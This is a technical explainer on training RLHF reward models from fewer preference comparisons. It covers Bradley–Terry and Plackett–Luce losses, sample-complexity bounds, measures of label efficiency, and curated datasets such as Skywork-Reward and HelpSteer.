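# Training reward models from fewer preference comparisons

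## How reward models learn from comparisons and how label efficiency is measured

A reward model is trained to predict, as a number, how well people would like a response to a given prompt. Developers of language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model produces responses and an algorithm adjusts it towards the ones that score well. There are too many responses for people to rate by hand, so the reward model scores them instead. It learns from a much smaller set of human judgements, called preference labels, which usually record which of two responses a person preferred.

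Preference labels are expensive, so researchers have proposed many ways to use fewer of them. Whether a proposal works depends on what a label contributes to the reward model and how savings are defined.

### From a choice to a trained policy

Annotators compare responses because comparing is easier than scoring responses or writing ideal ones. Scoring a response 7 out of 10 requires a stable sense of what 7 means, and writing an ideal answer takes time and skill. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, observe that people are often better at picking the better of two options than at writing a full response.

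*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A person asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. The label records only that preference, not whether the person chose the answer for the name or the caveat, or how close the decision was.

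Labels like this one enter in the middle of a longer process. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations that people have written. They then collect comparisons of model outputs and fit the reward model to them. In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

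Here x is a prompt, y a response from the policy π, r the reward model's score, and π_ref the fine-tuned model from the first stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that starting point, and τ sets how heavily the objective penalizes the movement. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. No annotator sees the responses at this stage, so the reward model has to extrapolate from the labels it already has.

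The usual design is a scalar reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the common construction, in which a small linear layer turns a language model's internal representation at the last token of the response into one number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment and then a score or verdict. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or train one.

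### The Bradley–Terry loss

A scalar model outputs numbers and a label is a choice, so training needs a rule that links the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each item a positive strength s, and the probability that item A beats item B is A's share of the combined strength:

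P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Writing each strength as s = e^r, where the score r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A), gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. To fit the model, one looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns that into a loss to minimise, which for a single pair is

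L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The gradient is simple. Write θ for the reward model's parameters. Then

∇L = −(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) · (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected)

where ∇ means the derivative with respect to θ. A training step therefore raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability that the model had given to the choice the person did not make.

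Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, the loss is 0.37 and the gradient weight is 0.31. The label changes the model only modestly because the model already ranked the two responses correctly. If the person had instead preferred the response scored 0.4, the gap would be −0.8, the probability 0.31, the loss 1.17 and the gradient weight 0.69, more than twice as large as before.

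When annotators disagree, their labels pull the reward gap between the two responses in opposite directions. If 69% prefer the first response and 31% the second, the average pull at a gap of 0.8 is 0.69 × 0.31 in each direction, so the two cancel and training settles there. The size of a gap can therefore show how divided people are, but only if the data contain enough labels on that pair, or on similar pairs, to reflect the division. One label per pair shows only which response was preferred. A mistaken label on a pair the model had ordered correctly does more harm than a wasted label, because it pulls the gap the wrong way with more weight than a correct label would have.

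This scalar model with this loss is the pairwise baseline, the usual point of comparison for methods that are supposed to need fewer labels.

### What comparisons can and cannot determine

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Add any number c(x) to every score for prompt x, and the difference does not change:

(r_chosen + c(x)) − (r_rejected + c(x)) = r_chosen − r_rejected

Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 fit the label exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. This constant may also differ from prompt to prompt. A network that shares parameters across prompts will end up with some constant for each prompt, but the loss does not favour any particular one. A response that scores 1.2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 0.4 on another.

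This does no harm for most uses. Picking the best response to a prompt requires only the order of the responses to that prompt. In the policy objective above, c(x) adds the same amount for every policy, so it doesn't change which one is best. Changing the scale of the scores, however, changes the predictions. Doubling the scores raises the gap from 0.8 to 1.6 and the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83, which fits different data.

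All this assumes that some set of scores fits people's preferences, but sometimes none does. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so no three scores can reproduce the cycle. Bradley–Terry leaves out much of the possible variation in preferences because it describes the n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities among n responses with only n − 1 free scores. For ten responses, there are 45 probabilities and 9 free scores.

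Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) examine this case in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and the model's. With enough data, training therefore finds the closest fit to people's choice probabilities that any scores allow. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the fit depends on which pairs are compared and how often.

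For example, suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the model predicts an even split for every pair. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the best fit scores A well above C, and the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C, when 70% actually prefer C.

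More labels do not fix this problem. Pukdee and colleagues took synthetic preferences that fitted the Bradley–Terry model and perturbed them so that no scores could fit. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in predicted probabilities from 0.069 to 0.028 on the original preferences, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 on the perturbed ones. Their practical guidance is that the Bradley–Terry model is safe if the chosen and rejected responses come from two sources sampled independently for each prompt, and doubtful if, for instance, somebody made the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

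### How fast the error falls

When the assumption does hold, the number of labels needed is clearest for a simplified reward model, in which the language model's representation φ(x, y) is fixed and training fits only the linear layer on top, so that r = θ · φ(x, y). Liu and colleagues explain that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

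For this model, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

error in θ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of labelled pairs, d the number of features and C a constant that grows with the range of the scores. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. The rate is also close to the best that any method could achieve on such data.

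The left-hand side weights the error in θ along each direction in feature space by how much the compared responses differ along that direction. For example, if the two responses in every training pair are equally long, no number of labels will limit the error in the weight for length. This weighting is also the starting point for choosing comparisons by how informative they are likely to be.

The bound grows with d, the number of features, which Liu and colleagues list as 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. By itself, this difference would mean that the larger model needs about five times as many labels. That doesn't make GPT-2 the better reward model, because the bound also assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the features. If the features miss something people care about, more labels can't remove the resulting error. In the extreme case, two responses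 have identical features, so a label on that pair gives the model no information. In a good representation, human preferences vary along relatively few directions, and the compared pairs cover those directions. Pretraining can provide much of this without any preference labels. Developers usually train the whole network, not only the last layer, so the square-root law is only a rough guide.

A smaller error in θ does not guarantee a better policy either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, no matter how many labels one collects beyond the first. This happens because the data hardly cover some responses. A pessimistic variant, which lowers the scores of poorly covered responses, avoids this problem.

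### Where GRPO fits

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes up often in this literature and is easy to misplace. For each prompt the policy produces a group of G responses, and a reward model or an automatic checker gives each one a reward r_i. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, which set how strongly training reinforces or suppresses each response. The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is

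A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Rewards of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding the same shift c(x) to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the rewards are equal, the formula divides by zero, so *OR Else* (2026) uses a version with a small floor under the denominator. The group mean replaces a critic, a separate network that earlier methods trained to estimate the expected reward, and this saves computation. GRPO trains a policy from existing rewards and does not itself learn from preference labels. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that in its simplest form the GRPO update is an average over all pairs of responses in the group. A group of 64 contains 2,016 pairs, but each comparison only subtracts one known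 reward from another, and no person has judged any of the pairs. If the policy is a generative reward model, preference labels can supply the reward, and the information about human preferences then comes from those labels rather than from GRPO.

### Four things to save

GRPO saves computation rather than preference labels. Researchers call a method "efficient" if it reduces any of at least four quantities: preference labels, distinct responses, training computation and scoring computation. A method can reduce one of these while increasing another.

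A team that collects one label on each of 10,000 pairs, with two fresh responses in every pair, has 10,000 labels and 20,000 distinct responses. If a second annotator judges every pair, the number of labels doubles and the number of responses stays the same. A person who ranks four responses produces six pairs, which can be counted as one label or six, and that choice can decide whether a method looks label-efficient. The six pairs carry less information than six independent ones. Lambert reports that pairs from the same prompt correlate so strongly that shuffling them naively into the training set made OpenAI's InstructGPT reward model overfit. When a simulated annotator (another model or a known reward function) replaces people, the number of human labels may fall to zero without the method learning any more from each label.

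Training computation is the computation used to fit the reward model, including any extra pretraining that gives it better features. Scoring computation is used each time the trained model evaluates responses. A scalar reward model scores each response in one pass, while a generative one writes out its assessment token by token. Judging responses in pairs can take even more computation, because 16 candidates require only 16 individual scores but 120 comparisons if every pair is compared.

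For labels, the most useful single figure is the break-even ratio:

break-even ratio = labels the new method needs / labels the baseline needs, for the same result

If the pairwise baseline needs 20,000 labels to reach a given accuracy and a new method needs 8,000, the ratio is 0.4. The new method saves money if each of its labels costs less than 2.5 times as much as a baseline label. This matters when annotators have to rate or rank responses as well as choose between them, since the extra work can make each label more expensive.

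Many experiments do not report this figure, only that one method scores higher when both are trained on the same dataset. Converting such a gain into labels requires the baseline's learning curve, which shows its results at several dataset sizes. Under the square-root law, a method with 10% less error at equal n has a ratio of 0.9² = 0.81, and a method with half the error has a ratio of 0.25. Real curves may not follow that law. If the baseline levels off below the new method's result, no number of baseline labels would match it, and the advantage lies in something other than label efficiency.

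The ratio can also change with the amount of data, so a saving measured at 1,000 labels may not hold at 100,000. In another synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues spread the true scores more evenly without changing their order, so that no two responses were nearly tied. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, but the gain shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

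### The same result, by which measure?

The most common measure is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. It is easy to compute, but disagreement between people limits how high it can go. If people split 69 to 31 on every test pair, even a perfect reward model would match only 69% of single labels. Near that limit, a difference of one percentage point may reflect a large difference in the number of training labels.

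Accuracy also depends on where the test pairs come from. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear layers on frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all of the layers on prompts and responses from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, labeled by a strong reward model. Besides accuracy, they measured the margin (the typical gap between scores) and connectivity (roughly how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter on the test set).

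| Training data (10,000 pairs) | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Every row uses the same number of labels, but the accuracies differ by eight points. Part of this difference comes from how well the subjects of the training data match those of the test, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF lean towards safety questions while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. A new method trained on its own dataset can therefore gain as much accuracy from a closer match to the test as from better learning.

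Reward benchmarks remove some of that freedom by giving everyone the same test set. RewardBench was the first, and Lambert lists successors such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, along with specialised sets for mathematics, images and agents. Some of their items have known correct answers, so human disagreement doesn't limit the accuracy a model can reach on them. Models trained on data that resemble the test set still have an advantage.

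Best-of-N quality comes closer to actual use. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and people or a trusted judge assess the pick. Only the order of the scores matters, mainly at the top. Misordering two poor responses lowers accuracy but doesn't change the pick, whereas a bad response with an inflated score can be picked over better ones. Because only the order matters, Sun and van der Schaar argue that a reward model need not be a Bradley–Terry model. A plain classifier that separates preferred from rejected responses can also get the order right, and often does better when the labels are noisy.

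Policy win rate is the measure furthest from the labels. Researchers train a policy against the reward model, then measure how often a judge prefers its responses to those of a reference policy. Developers ultimately want this result, but it also depends on the rest of the training run, including the algorithm, the KL penalty and the length of training. Length matters because true quality can rise at first and then fall as the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Win rates can therefore be used to compare two reward models only if the rest of the run is the same for both. If the judge is a language model, a higher win rate shows agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

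## Standard pairwise training on smaller, cleaner datasets

Better training data alone greatly improves the pairwise baseline. A new objective therefore has to beat the ordinary pairwise loss trained on good data, but many published baselines used poor data.

### Skywork-Reward: 82,000 pairs against 700,000

In 2024, open reward models often learned from large mixtures such as Preference 700K, which pools about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) assembled about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and then cut them to 81,973.

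About 93% of the 378,000 pairs came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models write both the prompts and the responses. A reward model called ArmoRM scores five responses to each prompt, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected responses. The Skywork team averaged those two scores for each pair, then kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM tended to rate a small model's responses above those of much larger ones, so the team lowered the small model's scores by hand before ranking. They dropped the non-adversarial pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, because an early version of their reward model already ordered most of them correctly. They kept only the adversarial pairs that the early model ordered correctly, since training on all of them reduced general accuracy more than it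 improved safety. The team did not claim that these rules of thumb were optimal.

| Training data | RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench, Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork mixture, unfiltered (378,000) | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork mixture, filtered (82,000) | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of sources. Switching mixtures gained 4.9 and 4.5 points. Filtering out more than three quarters of the new mixture gained another 0.7 and 1.2 points and cut training computation to about a fifth.

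Liu and colleagues then trained the same 27B model on the same 82,000 pairs with eight different losses. The plain Bradley–Terry loss scored highest, at 93.8, but five others were within a point of it. A classifier that labels each response good or bad on its own, the kind Sun and van der Schaar favour for noisy labels, scored lowest, at 87.6.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: people check a few, models check the rest

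*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that RewardBench gains above about 80 did not reliably carry over to newer benchmarks, so a high score is weak evidence of a good reward model. The paper also compared reward models trained in the same way on each popular open dataset. The model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4 over seven benchmarks, and the one trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9.

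To fix this, the team cleaned a pool of 40 million public pairs in two stages. In the first, people verified a "gold" set of pairs, and language models labeled a larger "silver" set to train the reward model. The team then tested the reward model on the gold pairs to find its weak spots. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool. They retrieved eight if the model had ordered the gold pair wrongly, and otherwise 8(1 − p) rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the right choice. For example, they retrieved one pair when p was 0.9 and four when it was 0.6. Language models then labeled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. The team ran this loop eight times and collected roughly a million pairs.

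The second stage was automated. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs, then kept each public pair whose original label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. This left about 26 million pairs. People who checked a sample of them agreed with 86% of the labels.

An 8B model trained on those pairs with the plain Bradley–Terry loss averaged 85.8 over the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In an experiment on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to outperform that 70B model, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting dataset barely improved the results.

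Much of the improvement depended on the human part of the process. Over the eight rounds, the average score rose from 70.0 to 72.2 with unfiltered data and from 71.0 to 79.0 with filtered data. When a reward model and language-model judges did the filtering without human-verified examples, the score reached only 74.2. The annotation method also mattered. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had machine-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they also followed the full protocol, which required a search engine for factual claims and had a language model run code. Each label in this dataset therefore took more work than a quick choice between two answers.

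The first-place rankings date from July 2025, and the commercial models in that comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Even then, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, scored 86.2 on JudgeBench, a test of judging correctness, against 80.0 for the 8B reward model. Developers often skip reward models where answers are checkable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a training recipe that verifies mathematics with rules, tests code by running it, and uses reward models for alignment and creative writing.

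### HelpSteer: several judgements for every pair

NVIDIA instead paid for new human labels. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people independently judged each pair of responses. Each annotator first rated both responses on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose a point on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better) and wrote a justification. The scale had no zero, so annotators couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

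The team kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and averaged them. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which those three were still more than two points apart, then the 22% of the remainder whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) follows the same procedure on a larger scale, with 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed relevant degrees for the science questions and work experience for the code, and they could search the web but not consult language models. The team then trained the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on different datasets, using a pairwise loss that gives strong preferences more weight.

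| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, all subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, English subsets only | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only (8,063 samples) | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, science only (4,918 samples) | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Skywork's 2024 pairs | 73.6% | 64.9% |

A reward model trained on only the science subset, an eighth of the data, does as well as one trained on the full dataset. A model trained on only the multilingual subset does better than the full-dataset model on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore length and formatting. Training on the English data made the model favour long answers more than training on the multilingual data did.

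However, that advantage did not carry over to policy training. Wang and colleagues trained a policy against each reward model and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. The policy scored 62.4 before training, 87.0 after training with the English reward model, and only 69.8 after training with the multilingual one. The subset that scores best on one benchmark can therefore be a poor choice for training a policy.

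### Learning how much each pair should count

Filters like these are all or nothing, and people have to invent the rules. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, a study from October 2026, instead learn a weight for every training pair. The reward model minimises

weighted loss = Σ w_i · L_i

where L_i is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on pair i and w_i is its weight, initially 1. A separate, trusted set of comparisons, the target set, represents what the model should be good at. After a stretch of training, the method computes how the loss on the target set would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more, and updates the weights:

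w_i ← max(0, w_i − η · ∂(target loss)/∂w_i)

Here η is a step size. Computing the derivative requires backpropagating through the training steps, usually a tenth of a training run at a time. Each update raises the weight of pairs that improved performance on the target and lowers the weight of those that hurt it. The process repeats over several complete runs.

The training data were 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Driss and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, label the same pairs, and it matched the human choice on 68% of them. The reward models were small, with half a billion parameters.

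The gains differed by target. On the STEM target, which consists of mathematics, science and code comparisons judged by qualified annotators or by checking the answer, weighting reduced the loss on held-out pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing useful for STEM from the Arena data. The geometric mean probability that the model gave to the right choice rose from 52% to 57%. In a comparison with methods that keep or drop whole pairs, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, and the best of the other methods reached 0.619.

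The Expert target is a curated set of demanding, specialised Arena prompts, closer to the training data. Weighting lowered the loss for every size of training set, but the study plots these gains without giving numbers. On the full training set, the later weight updates overfitted the target. In almost all cases, weighting also undid the damage from mixing in 10,000 comparisons from suspected bots. A third target was the ranking of the chatbots themselves, and weights tuned for it raised the rank correlation with Arena's human-based ranking from 0.54 to 0.63.

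All of this still requires labels. The STEM target used 6,796 comparisons that were more expensive than the Arena votes, and the Expert target used 3,000. When the team gave every method the same budget of STEM pairs, putting 250 in the target set and training on the rest worked best. Computation also increases, reaching about 58 GPU-hours in one run on 77,000 pairs, though weights learned with the small model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters.

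### Why removing pairs can beat adding them

Suppose a share ε of labels is flipped at random. For two closely matched responses, this multiplies the average signal in the labels by 1 − 2ε and leaves their variance about the same. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal, so each label carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one.

Take the human Arena votes as clean and Gemini's 32% disagreement as random error. Both are simplifications. A Gemini label is then worth 0.36² = 0.13 of a human one. Driss and colleagues mixed 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini. Counted equally, the mixture is worth

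(45,000 + 0.36 · 110,000)² / 155,000 ≈ 46,000

clean labels, hardly more than the human labels alone. Had Gemini disagreed on 35% of pairs, the mixture would have been worth only 39,000, and deleting all 110,000 machine labels would have improved the result. With ideal weights the original mixture is worth about 59,000. The experiment followed this pattern: without weights the mixture did no better than the 45,000 human labels, and with weights it did better than either source.

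Systematic errors are worse because more data reinforces them. If a labelling model favours long answers, training on ten times as many of its labels will teach the reward model that preference more firmly. Driss and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear model in which half the training labels carry a small consistent error. Training on all the data and then fine-tuning on the target leaves some error however much data is added, while choosing the best subset drives the error to zero. The proof assumes that the best subset can be found, but the practical method only approximates it.

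Correct labels can also hurt a reward model's performance if they reflect different criteria from the ones it is tested on. Annotators of HelpSteer3's code subset were told to reward comments and good style. A reward model trained only on that subset scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems, where only correctness counts, while one trained on the science subset scored 66.7%.

Filtering can also fail. In the same study, TracIn, a method that estimates each pair's influence on the target, gave a STEM loss of 0.643 when it kept 90% of the Arena pairs, but 1.739, far worse than guessing, when it kept 10%. The preferred answer was the shorter one in 81% of the pairs in that 10% subset, compared with 40% in the full set, so the model may have learned to reward brevity.

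### Labels missing from the final count

A curated dataset takes more labelling than its size suggests. HelpSteer2-Preference has 7,118 usable pairs, but the discard rates imply that people judged about 10,000. At three to five judgements each, that makes 30,000 to 50,000 preference labels, or four to seven for each usable pair.

Models judged most of Skywork's 82,000 pairs. About 14,000 are based on human labels, while GPT-4 judged 8,500 and ArmoRM judged the remaining 59,500. ArmoRM was trained on Preference 700K, the larger mixture that Skywork's dataset outperformed. The 82,000 pairs are therefore partly a distillation of the 700,000, and they do not show that a team starting from nothing would need only 82,000 labels.

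Training on another model's labels can also inflate a reward model's test scores. In RewardBench's hardest chat category, Wang and colleagues found that their best HelpSteer2 model scored within 2.2 points of Skywork's 27B model on the parts where people had set the right answers, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had set them. A plausible reason is that Skywork's model was trained on GPT-4's judgements.

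Liu and colleagues estimate that humans verified fewer than 500,000 pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, so the true number may be well below 500,000. Training on 290,000 pairs was enough to beat the 70B model, but those pairs came out of this whole process, so their number doesn't measure what the process cost.

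### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of training methods first requires the same base model. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Skywork's reward model averaged 79.3 when it started from Qwen3-8B and 85.8 from Llama-3.1-8B. A new loss tested on Llama-3.1-8B and compared with a baseline on Qwen3-8B would appear to gain 6.5 points even if it had no effect.

Comparisons between methods should also use the same prompts and responses, with labels in the form each method needs. To compare pairwise training with models that predict ratings, Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label on the same responses, because preferences inferred from ratings had worked poorly in early tests. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response, and converting ratings into preferences would lose that information.

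Methods should also be tuned with equal care before they are compared. The team searched for a learning rate separately for each method, and the best rate for the plain pairwise loss was 50% higher than for the version that weights pairs by preference strength. At their best learning rates, the plain loss scored 91.5 on RewardBench, the weighted loss 92.7 and the rating model 93.0.

The number of labels is the hardest to match because the count should include discarded judgements, target and validation sets, and any labels used to train the starting model. Human and machine labels should be counted separately. When Wang and colleagues started the plain pairwise model from the rating model instead of from scratch, its score rose from 91.5 to 92.7, the same gain as the weighted loss had produced. If they had used the rating model as a starting point only for a new objective, the gain from the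 ratings would have been wrongly attributed to the objective.

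## Learning from rankings of several responses

An annotator who has read four responses to a prompt can rank all four instead of only choosing the better of two. The ranking provides more information than a single choice, but most theoretical analyses count it as one query. Whether ranking saves human work depends on how much more information it provides and how much longer it takes.

### The Plackett–Luce model

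The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is its share of the combined strength e^r of the responses still available. If y_1 comes first and y_K last, the probability of the whole ranking is

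P(y_1 ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏_{j=1}^{K−1} e^(r_j) / (e^(r_j) + e^(r_{j+1}) + … + e^(r_K))

Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the first response ranks first with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. The second then beats the third with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731. The correct ranking therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, so annotators would produce some other order slightly more than half the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which for two responses is the Bradley–Terry loss.

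The same formula covers partial rankings. If the annotator ranks only the top k responses, the likelihood includes only the first k factors, and if they pick only the best, it includes only the first. The model assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on which others are shown. It also assumes that annotators choose between the last two responses by the same rule they use to choose the first, so if they get careless near the bottom of the ranking, the model gives those choices too much weight.

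### Splitting a ranking into pairs

To train InstructGPT's reward model on rankings, OpenAI converted each ranking of K responses into all K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted those with the pairwise loss instead of this likelihood, as Tang and Feng (2025) describe in *Beyond Pairwise*. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36.

These pairs are not independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds nothing to the first two. Three independent comparisons could also form a cycle, which a ranking can never contain. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model gives cycles a combined probability of 12.7%. An annotator who misjudges one response out of four can also get three of the six pairs wrong.

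Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking conveys at most log2(24) ≈ 4.6 bits, while six independent pairwise choices could convey six. For nine responses, the limit is 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could convey.

### What splitting loses

Zhu and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting rankings, again for a reward that is linear in fixed features. They proved that both converge on the true parameters if people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model. With enough data, the full likelihood is more efficient, meaning its estimates vary less for the same number of rankings. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error at K = 4 and K = 9, with a wider gap at K = 9.

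The loss is simple to calculate if the responses are sampled independently and people find them about equally good. We can then measure the value of a ranking of K responses by the number of independent pairwise comparisons that would give the same precision. This number is 2(K − H_K) with the full likelihood, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and 3K(K−1) / (2(K+1)) after splitting.

| Responses ranked | Pairs produced | Worth in independent pairs, full likelihood | Worth in independent pairs, after splitting |
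|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs wastes only about 6% of the information in a ranking of four responses and about 12.5% in a ranking of nine. Counting the pairs as independent labels is a much larger error, because the six pairs from a ranking of four carry less information than four independent pairs. These figures change when some responses are clearly better than others.

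By the same calculation, picking only the best of K responses is worth 2(1 − 1/K) independent pairs. For K = 5 that is 1.6, less than the 2.3 for a full ranking of three. But in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) found that ranking three options worked as well per query as choosing the best of five in simulated driving and lunar-landing tasks.

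### Pessimism and coverage

Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the policy keeps losing reward no matter how many labels one collects. The example applies to rankings as well as pairs. A policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated score will tend to pick responses whose scores are too high by chance.

Pessimism corrects for this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

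pessimistic value = estimated value − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the responses that the policy picks, and v is a reference vector, such as the most common features in the data. Σ summarises the feature differences between the responses that annotators compared, λ is a small constant and f sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is large if the policy's responses differ from the reference in ways that the comparisons rarely covered. Suppose response A has an estimated score of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.1, while B has an estimated score of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.8. Subtracting the penalties gives pessimistic scores of 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, so A now ranks above B.

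The guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires the data to cover the responses that the best policy would choose, but not every possible response. The policy's shortfall in reward then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. If the data lack this coverage, pessimism can steer the policy away from responses whose reward is uncertain but can't identify the best one. Rankings can help because four varied responses cover more feature differences than two. The exact penalty is impractical for large networks, but Zhu and colleagues see the usual pull towards the starting policy as serving a similar purpose.

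### Do longer rankings help?

Early theory showed no benefit from longer rankings. Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full likelihood gets worse in proportion to K², although they suspected that their analysis was loose. Their bound for split rankings does not depend directly on K, because it averages over the pairs within a ranking, so six pairs from one ranking count no more than a single pair. The bounds in two later analyses by other researchers grew with K³.

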